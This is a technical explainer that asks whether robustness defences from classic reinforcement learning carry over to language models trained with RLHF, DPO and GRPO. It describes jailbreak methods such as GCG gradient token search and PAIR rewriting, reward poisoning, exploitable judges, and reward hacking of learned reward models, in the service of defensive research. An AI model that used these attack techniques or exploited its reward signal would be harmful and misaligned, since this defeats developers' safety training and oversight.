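# Defences from classic reinforcement learning applied to language models trained with RLHF: what transfers and what does not

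## What are the classic defences, and what is RLHF?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Combined with neural networks, the method produced strong game-playing programs and controllers for simulated robots. Researchers soon found that small, deliberate changes to the inputs of these systems could ruin their behaviour, and the field of robust reinforcement learning developed to prevent this. Meanwhile, developers of language models adopted reinforcement learning for the last stage of training, first with rewards learned from human judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) and later with rewards from automatic checkers. The learning methods transferred largely unchanged, but it is much less obvious that the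 defences did or could.

### The Markov decision process

The standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem is as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

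Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a common test environment, is a simulated two-dimensional robot that has to run. The controller receives 17 numbers: eight positions and angles and nine velocities. Its action is six torques at the leg joints, each between −1 and 1. A physics simulator computes the transitions. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, so driving all six joints at full strength lowers the reward by 0.6, the same as running 0.6 metres per second slower. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds.

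A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the trained system seen as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one run through the environment, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

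### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can tamper with the observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this as the state-adversarial MDP. The true state is $s$, but the policy receives $\nu(s)$, which the attacker picks from a perturbation set $B(s)$, for instance all readings within a distance ε of the real one. The next state still follows from $s$, not from $\nu(s)$. For example, a car that receives a false GPS position steers for that position but moves from its real one, so it can hit a wall. The attacker is restricted to $B(s)$ because the problem becomes trivial if the attacker can show the policy anything. Even a small set can do serious damage. In a three-state toy problem from the paper, where the attacker could make one state look like another, the policy that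 is optimal without an attacker earned no reward, while a random policy, which ignores its observations, still earned some.

An attacker can also change the dynamics, such as the friction, the mass or some other part of the transition rule, while the policy still receives the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), points out that a false observation does harm only if it changes the action, whereas a change in the dynamics alters everything that follows, whatever the policy does. An attacker may also be a second player in the same environment, who falsifies nothing but acts to lower the first player's return.

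That leaves the rewards, which a policy uses only during training. Schott and colleagues set them aside because their subject is robustness in use. Other researchers have studied reward poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the rewards a learner trains on, and *RoAd-RL* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses found across the whole training process. It is a much more immediate concern when the reward comes from thousands of human judgements than when it is a formula in a robot simulator.

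### Three families of defence

Adversarial training exposes the policy, while it learns, to the worst inputs an attacker can find against it. It replaces the maximisation of $J(\pi)$ with a max-min problem, $\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu)$, in which $\nu$ ranges over the permitted perturbations. The idea came from image classification, but in reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding attacked observations to training made learning unstable in most environments or added little protection against strong attacks. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, they report that an earlier attempt of this kind had raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. They instead added a regulariser, a term in the training loss that penalises the policy when its action probabilities at $s$ differ from those at any $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$. The attacker's strength is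 also hard to set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that perturbations compound along an episode, so an attack that is too strong makes the task unsolvable and leaves nothing to learn from, while a weak one teaches no robustness.

Game-theoretic training makes the attacker a learner too. One policy trains to do the task while another trains to spoil it, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, no opponent within the rules of the game can push the equilibrium policy's expected return below the equilibrium value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) applied this scheme to observation attacks by alternating between training the policy and training the attacker. Zhang and colleagues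 also cite work by Pinto and others in which a learned opponent made controllers more robust to changed mass and friction, so practice against an adversary can help even where there is no adversary. However, two neural networks that train in alternation may not reach an equilibrium. For observation attacks, the target is also less well defined, because Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state at once.

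Verifiable defences aim for proof. One form is a certificate, which proves that no attack within a stated budget can change an output or push a return below a bound. The best-known way to get one is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observation many times, runs the policy on each noisy copy, and aggregates the outputs. For a classifier, if one class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a radius around the input within which the smoothed output cannot change. Shields are also verifiable defences. A shield checks each action against safety rules before it is carried out and replaces any action that breaks them with a safe one. Schott and colleagues note that this requires someone to know the hazards beforehand and be able to write down both the constraint and the safe alternative.

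### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF started with simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody could write a good reward formula. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. They used 700 comparisons per task in eight robotics tasks built on the same physics simulator as Half Cheetah. RLHF had some allowance for a faulty reward from the beginning, because they averaged several reward networks and assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

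RLHF for language models has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, made this version the template. The sizes below come from that paper.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them.

In the second stage, people compare responses. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model $r_\theta(x, y)$, a network that reads prompt $x$ and response $y$ and outputs one number, then learns to reproduce the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.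 The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the model gives it a 73% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. The data are noisy even without an attacker, as OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

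The third stage is reinforcement learning proper. The fine-tuned model becomes the policy, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. It measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a frozen reference model, usually the one from stage one. The penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, since a policy that strays can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors (reward hacking). It only superficially resembles the regulariser of Zhang and colleagues, which compares one policy's behaviour on a clean input and a perturbed one. The KL penalty compares two policies on the same input,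 so nothing in it discourages the policy from behaving quite differently when somebody rewords the prompt.

How does this fit the MDP? Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the correspondence term by term, and beside the running robot it looks like this:

| | Half Cheetah | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | positions and velocities of the body | the prompt and the text so far |
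| Action | six torques | the next token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Transition | simulated physics | the new token joins the text |
| Reward | at every step | one score for the finished response |
| Discount γ | usually below 1 | 1 |

Language model training fits the reinforcement learning framework closely enough that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy, runs on language models with little change. The InstructGPT paper describes the setup even more simply, as a "bandit environment" that presents a prompt, receives a whole response, returns one reward and ends the episode.

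Commercial developers seldom run the three stages only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which recommends thinking of RLHF as a continuing process, they keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the test prompts. An attacker who wants to slip in false comparisons therefore has more than one opportunity.

### DPO, verifiers and GRPO

Much current training departs from this template, and the departures change what a defence has to work with.

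Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But solve the equation for the reward, and you get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

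$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising this loss makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest corrections where the policy currently orders the pair wrongly. The method doesn't require training a reward model or sampling new responses during training. Without a reward model, defences that harden one cannot be applied, and a corrupted comparison enters the policy's loss directly.

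Training on verifier rewards removes the human judge instead. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives two typical checks, comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution and running generated code against a test suite. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the method with removing both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. That seems right, but the reward can still be wrong, because a test suite that misses a bug will reward the faulty code every time.

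Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) changes how training turns rewards into updates. PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a response one should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced that network with a comparison inside a group: sample several responses to the same prompt (64 in its experiments), score them all, and measure each against the average. The advantage of response $i$ is

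$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_G}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the response receives the same advantage. Suppose a group has four responses, of which only A is correct. The table gives the advantages with a sound verifier and with one that wrongly accepts B.

| Response | Reward (sound) | Advantage | Reward (B wrongly accepted) | Advantage |
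|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

One false mark flips the sign for B, so the update now makes a wrong answer more likely. It also shrinks the credit for A and nearly doubles the penalty on C and D, although the verifier judged all three correctly. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) build on the sign flip in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Considered on its own, a response becomes more or less likely according to the sign of its advantage, and the size determines only by how much. They use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With the sound verifier, this would give +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others. If the verifier had rejected all four responses,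 their rewards would be equal and the group would provide no training signal.

The KL penalty has become optional in this line of work. *DeepSeekMath* kept it, with a coefficient of 0.04. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both omit it so that the policy explores more freely. A model trained on verifier rewards may therefore have lacked even this restraint.

### What it means for a defence to transfer

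A defence can work on language models in at least three senses, and it may work in one but not another. The regulariser of Zhang and colleagues is a good test case because it comes with an algorithm, a theorem and measurements.

The algorithm transfers if it can run on a language model. This one can, because it needs only action probabilities, which every language model outputs, and perturbed inputs, which could be misspelt or reworded prompts.

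The guarantee transfers if its assumptions still hold. Zhang and colleagues proved that the return a policy loses under the worst observation attack is at most $\alpha$ times the largest difference, in total variation distance, between its action probabilities at a state and at a permitted perturbation of that state. The constant is

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

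with $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute size. This is loose even for robots. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while two returns can never differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the theorem has content only if the action probabilities shift by about one percentage point or less. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, $\alpha$ is infinite. One could prove another bound for episodes of limited length, but that would be a new theorem, and it would still need a perturbation set for text, where no natural distance ε exists.

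The benefit transfers if the measured gain survives an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. This can happen without any guarantee, and for language models it may be the most one can hope for. Classic defences have fallen short here before. Defensive distillation, a general defence for neural networks, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and Schott and colleagues report that it still leaves models open to several kinds of attack. The early defences for the state-adversarial MDP also fell short. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes them as not robust enough against stronger attacks, and attributes the weakness to the lack of a practical training adversary that could estimate long-term reward. A gain measured only against attacks older than the defence is therefore optimistic, by an amount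 that stays unknown until someone attacks the defence itself.

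## How does text generation differ from continuous control?

The performance guarantee of Zhang and colleagues breaks down for language models because of the discount factor. Classic defences also rest on several other assumptions that suited robots and video games. Some of these fail for generated text, but a few hold better for text than they did for robots.

### What the two settings share

Both kinds of policy learn by policy gradient. In its basic form, the update follows

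$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage of action $a_t$. The formula works for torques and tokens alike, so a defence that only adjusts the advantages, or adds a term to the loss, can usually run on a language model.

Classic reinforcement learning already included tasks with discrete actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the subject with CartPole, a textbook task in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Zhang and colleagues tested their regulariser on four Atari video games as well as on simulated robots, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Atari was also among the first uses of rewards learned from human comparisons. Text generation differs from Atari more in its input than in its actions.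 A game screen is a grid of brightness values, each of which can shift slightly, while a prompt is a sequence of symbols that have no intermediate values between them.

The actions differ in number and in how distinct their effects are. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues penalised the policy whenever a perturbed screen could change its top-ranked action, which makes sense for a handful of joystick moves with distinct effects. A language model picks from roughly 50,000 tokens, many of them interchangeable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) compares two answers that open with "You" and "To", a difference that doesn't affect whether either is harmful. In another of its examples, using 2.2 grams of a compound instead of 2.3 makes it a different laboratory procedure. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of damage.

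### One action per token or one per response

Researchers describe text generation in two ways, both defined in *CPGD* (2025). The token-level view treats each token as an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives a full version of this view, with no discounting, no fixed length, and the whole score given at the end-of-sequence token. The response-level view treats the complete response as a single action, as in the bandit setup of the InstructGPT paper.

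RLHF in practice mixes the two. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the reward model scores whole responses, while PPO optimises token by token with the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{before the last token} \\ r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{at the last token} \end{cases}$$

and an entropy bonus supplies the rest of the KL penalty. They call the combination a contradiction, though it has plainly not stopped PPO from working.

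For ordinary chat, treating the whole response as a single action may be better than treating each token as one. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) found that a basic policy gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across the models and datasets tested, and that treating partial responses as states was unnecessary. GRPO similarly gives every token of a response the same advantage.

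The choice of view also decides what happens to the guarantee. If a response is one action, there is no later reward to discount. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in the formula for $\alpha$ leaves $2R_{\max}$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{loss from reading } x' \text{ instead of } x \;\le\; 2R_{\max}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x), \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

This is finite, and a direct proof takes one line. But the distance is now between distributions over whole responses. There are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the bound is small only if the two prompts produce nearly the same distribution over all of them.

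GRPO has no critic, a network that estimates the future return of each action (here, each token). This is a drawback for robustness research, because several classic attacks and defences use one. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a language model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, are the optimal action values for some reward function, so every language model formally contains a critic. They also warn that this reward function may not be smooth or well behaved. It also need not match the reward the designers intend.

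### What counts as a small change

The state-adversarial MDP makes the perturbation set part of the problem. Formally it is a six-tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, B, R, p, \gamma)$, an ordinary MDP plus the mapping $B$ from each state to its perturbation set, and the value of a policy under attack satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

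The false state $\nu(s)$ appears only inside the policy.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues took $B(s)$ to be a ball, $\{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$, so no single reading can change by more than ε. They set ε to 0.075 on normalised readings for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and to one brightness level out of 255 for Atari. A state that close to $s$ still means roughly the same thing, so the right action for $s$ is usually about right for $\hat{s}$ too.

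Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no such ball exists for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Image researchers adopted the ball because the correct label depends on the input, so swapping a cat for a dog and getting the answer "dog" isn't an attack. Harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so they count almost any prompt that elicits it as an attack, except in trivial cases such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage. Even for images, they consider robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient.

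One can still pick a set, for instance all ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it has

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93} \approx 10^{94}$$

members. At a billion per second, checking them all would take about $10^{85}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

However, the classic methods can still work when the set of possible changes is very large. If each pixel of an 84 by 84 Atari screen, a common format, can keep its brightness or move by one level, there are well over $10^{2000}$ possible screens, far more than the number of 20-token additions. The pixel set is manageable because nearby screens have similar effects and a search can cross the set in small steps. Zhang and colleagues could also use convex relaxation, a technique that bounds a network's output over the whole ball of allowed perturbations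 at once. Text has no comparable geometry, since adding the token "not" can reverse a request and a paraphrase can replace every token without changing the meaning.

Researchers can still define a ball of perturbations (all those up to a fixed size) if they perturb the model's hidden states, its internal activations, instead of its text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, studied noise in the hidden states, along with pruning and quantisation, two ways of compressing a network. They report that applying perturbations during reinforcement learning made the policies more robust. This result is directly relevant to whether a compressed copy of a model still behaves well, but much less relevant to hostile prompts, because a ball of hidden states doesn't correspond to any definite set of prompts.

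### A false observation needs a true state

In the state-adversarial sense, a robust policy acts about as well when it observes a false state $\hat{s}$ as when it observes the true state $s$. This definition applies to text when typing errors or a clumsy paraphrase turn a user's request $x$ into $x'$. The true state is then $(x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, but the model reads $(x', y_{<t})$. The reward is still $r(x, y)$, which measures how well the response serves the original request. The adversary in the definition is stronger than the real one because it can choose a new false state at every step, while a corrupted prompt stays the same for the whole response.

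A jailbreak has no separate true state $x$ for the model's behaviour to match. The attacker is the user, the hostile prompt is the state, and the model reads it exactly as written. A defender could treat a plain version of the request as the true state and train the model to refuse the disguised version as it refuses the plain one. That is a sensible target, but most of the difficulty is in working out what each disguised prompt is really asking for.

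A short addition to a prompt can change the right response. Suppose somebody asks about the safe dose of a medicine, then adds a sentence saying that they want to hurt a relative. The model should answer the original prompt but refuse the extended one. A regulariser that treated the addition as a small perturbation would push the model to respond similarly to both.

### Gradients stop at the embeddings

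Schott and colleagues describe gradient attacks as the greatest threat to a neural network whose internals an attacker can see. The attacker computes how a chosen loss changes with each input value, then shifts the inputs in the harmful direction, within the budget ε. The direction of the shift matters. An undefended Hopper controller scored 3,168 on average without an attack, 2,915 with random noise of the permitted size, and 734 under the strongest optimised attack that Zhang and colleagues tried with the same ε. Adversarial training relies on this kind of search for harmful inputs.

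A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Gradients give a direction in which to move that vector, but the shifted vector generally matches no token, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect. Rando and colleagues describe discrete search over prompts as extremely inefficient and close to random search. The search also lacks a clear objective because there is no formula for harm, so automated attacks often maximise a proxy, such as the probability that the response opens by agreeing to help. Citing work from 2024, Rando and colleagues report that human attackers still found worse failures than automated methods did.

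A poor search over text leaves a model's weaknesses in place and makes them harder to measure, so a defence may survive an automated attack only because the attack's optimiser was weak. Defenders can still use gradients in training by perturbing the embeddings directly, but this trains the model against inputs that nobody can type.

### Fixed dynamics and errors that stay

In text generation, the next state is the old one with a token added. Lambert goes further and says that RLHF has no state transitions, because a completion doesn't determine the next prompt. The usual CartPole simulator is also deterministic, but its equations contain the masses of the cart and the pole, the pole's length and the strength of gravity, and the real values may differ from the simulated ones. Adding a token involves no such parameters, so defences against altered friction or mass, including training against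 an opponent that pushes the robot, don't apply to single-turn chat. This changes when a model calls tools, because their replies can make transitions random, a case that *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) allows for.

Fixed dynamics also help with training. A developer can return to exactly the same state as often as necessary, which is not possible with a physical robot. GRPO relies on this to sample dozens of responses to one prompt.

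Errors can build up in both settings, but a controller normally gets fresh measurements. A Pong paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can often move back in the next. In text generation, a wrong token stays in the state and influences every later token, even if the model later writes a correction.

How fast do small shifts add up? Suppose that a changed prompt moves the next-token distribution by at most $\delta$ in total variation whenever the response so far is the same. One can then pair the two sampling processes so that they agree on all $T$ tokens with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$, which gives

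$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x), \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le 1 - (1-\delta)^T$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 0.63 for 100 tokens and above 0.9999 for 1,000. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound on lost reward is almost useless for a long response, even though only one percentage point of probability shifts at each token. A successful jailbreak can shift far more at a single token, such as one where a refusal turns into agreement. Certificates have a related problem because, as Ghitu and Wicker explain, a proof about one token assumes that all earlier tokens have stayed the same.

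### One score, often from a learned judge

The continuous-control task Half Cheetah gives 1,000 rewards per episode, while a language model usually gets one per response. Lambert contrasts RLHF's learned reward model with standard reinforcement learning, where the agent's designer treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment. A defender can improve a learned reward, but an attacker can also corrupt it. The first RLHF experiments used learned rewards to train simulated robots, and the practice later became normal for language models.

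Random errors partly cancel when many scores are summed. If each of 1,000 step rewards carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}\,\sigma$, or about $32\sigma$. The sum of the true rewards grows roughly a thousandfold, so the relative error is about 32 times smaller than for one step. When a whole response gets only one score, the error in that score isn't reduced this way. Training averages over many responses, but a learned judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar responses, and averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake.

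It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. In Hopper, the simulator computes the return, so an attack's success can be measured by how far the return falls. For jailbreaks, researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether the output is harmful. Rando and colleagues object that many of these judges count any response other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, and that the judges may themselves be open to attack. Adversarial and game-theoretic training both need a payoff to optimise. If a fallible judge provides it, the attacker can learn to exploit the judge instead of finding real weaknesses in the policy.

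### A pretrained starting point

Robot controllers typically start as random networks, while RLHF starts with a fluent model. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this makes learning much more stable, because the pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their runs, the clipping that PPO uses to block large updates took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Adversarial training, which destabilised many controllers, may therefore disrupt a language model less, but this is a guess because these runs had no attacker.

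Starting from a pretrained model also has a drawback. A controller that has only learned to run has few other skills for an attacker to exploit, but a language model has learned a huge range of behaviour in pretraining, some of it unwanted. Training with a KL penalty never completely removes that behaviour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this for verifier rewards of 1 and 0. Ideally, training would produce the base model restricted to correct responses, but the optimum of the penalised objective keeps some probability on wrong ones for every $\beta > 0$. At that optimum, the probability of a wrong response relative to a correct one falls by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. This figure assumes perfect optimisation on a prompt that training covers, but an attacker will look for prompts that training doesn't cover.

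*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with and without the penalty and found little difference in performance. GRPO without the penalty raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%. The paper takes the small gap between the two training methods as a sign that the policy stays close to the base model even without the penalty. Accuracy is weak evidence for that, because two models can score the same in mathematics and still respond differently to a hostile prompt.

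### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Continuous control | Text generation | Defence affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | A ball of radius ε that roughly preserves meaning | No agreed ball; 20 added tokens allow about $10^{94}$ variants | Adversarial training, certificates |
| True state | A real state behind the false observation | Present for typing errors and paraphrases; a hostile prompt is itself the state | Regularisers that match behaviour on clean and perturbed inputs |
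| Gradients | Reach the observation | Reach the embeddings but not the tokens | Adversarial training, and the attacks used to test any defence |
| Dynamics | Physics with parameters that can change | Appending a token; nothing to alter in single-turn chat | Training against altered physics, which has no role here |
| Errors over time | Fresh measurements allow correction | A changed token affects all later ones | Bounds on lost return, certificates for single actions |
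| Discount | Below 1 | 1, or irrelevant if the response is one action | The performance bound of Zhang and colleagues |
| Reward | Usually a formula, at every step | Usually one score per response, from a learned judge or a verifier | Corrections for noisy rewards, and games that need a reliable payoff |
| Starting point | Random network | Pretrained model, often held near a reference | Adversarial training, perhaps more stable; KL penalties, which leave unwanted behaviour possible |

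## Does adversarial training on perturbed inputs carry over?

Although text has no agreed perturbation set and is hard to search, researchers have adapted adversarial training to language models in three ways. They search over real prompts, perturb the model's internal vectors, or train the model to answer the same way with and without a misleading addition to the prompt. All three reduce the success of standard attacks. Whether the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence is much more doubtful, and defences for control tasks have a better record here.

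### The defence in its original setting

A PPO controller outputs a normal distribution over torques, with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$. SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO), the version that Zhang and colleagues built for such controllers, adds a multiple of this term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu_\theta(\hat{s}) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu_\theta(\hat{s}) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

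For each visited state $s$, the inner maximisation picks the permitted false reading $\hat{s}$ that shifts the mean action most, relative to the policy's own randomness. If one torque has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the worst reading shifts its mean by 0.5, that state adds 0.5 to the sum. A plain gradient search that starts from the true reading stays there, because the gradient is zero at $\hat{s} = s$. Zhang and colleagues therefore either added random noise to the search or minimised an upper bound from convex relaxation.

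A smooth policy can still choose badly, for instance where two neighbouring states need opposite actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* addresses this weakness with alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). While the policy is held fixed, finding its worst attacker means solving an ordinary MDP. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a shift that the algorithm clips to the perturbation set, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. ATLA trains the policy and the attacker in turn, one update each. Its best versions also give the policy a memory, because one falsified observation is not enough to identify the state.

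On Half Cheetah, with each normalised reading off by up to 0.15, the average returns were:

| Training method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 |
| Adversarial training with a weaker attacker | 5,241 | 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and a smoothness regulariser | 6,157 | 4,806 |

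SA-PPO's normal return is 49% lower than the undefended controller's, but an attacker can reduce that lower return by only 17%. The last combination lowers normal return by 13% and does far better under attack. Training against a weaker attacker, which follows the gradient of a learned value estimate, helped comparatively little.

The right-hand column gives each controller's lowest return across six types of attack, with hundreds of attackers per controller. One type, the learned attacker, was new. The undefended controller's return was 489 under the strongest earlier attack and −660 under the learned attacker, meaning the robot ran backwards. For SA-PPO, which predates the learned attacker, the return fell only from 3,283 to 3,028.

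Simpler adversarial training was severely unstable on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues attacked a controller in half of its training steps, and it then scored 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

### Searching for hostile prompts

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is the most literal translation to language models, because its attacker has to produce real tokens. It comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful requests. The attacker is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses gradients to propose token substitutions, tries them out, and keeps those that make a chosen harmful opening $t$ more likely. The inner problem is therefore to minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(t \mid x)$ over token strings $x$. The policy then trains on the sum

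$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(t \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term of R2D2's loss makes the harmful opening less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third is ordinary supervised training on harmless conversations. R2D2 never requires working out the true request behind a disguised prompt, because every prompt in its attack pool is harmful and the right answer is always to refuse. A model that refuses everything also minimises the first two terms, and only the third discourages this.

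One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so a training run of 500 updates with eight attacked prompts each would need over 1,300 GPU-hours if every attack started from scratch. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts, improves eight of them with five search steps before each update, and resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

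GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. Every attack succeeded less often than it did against Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without R2D2, but the drop was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds. Conversation quality was slightly lower, at 6.0 on the MT-Bench test compared with 6.5 for an instruction-tuned Mistral.

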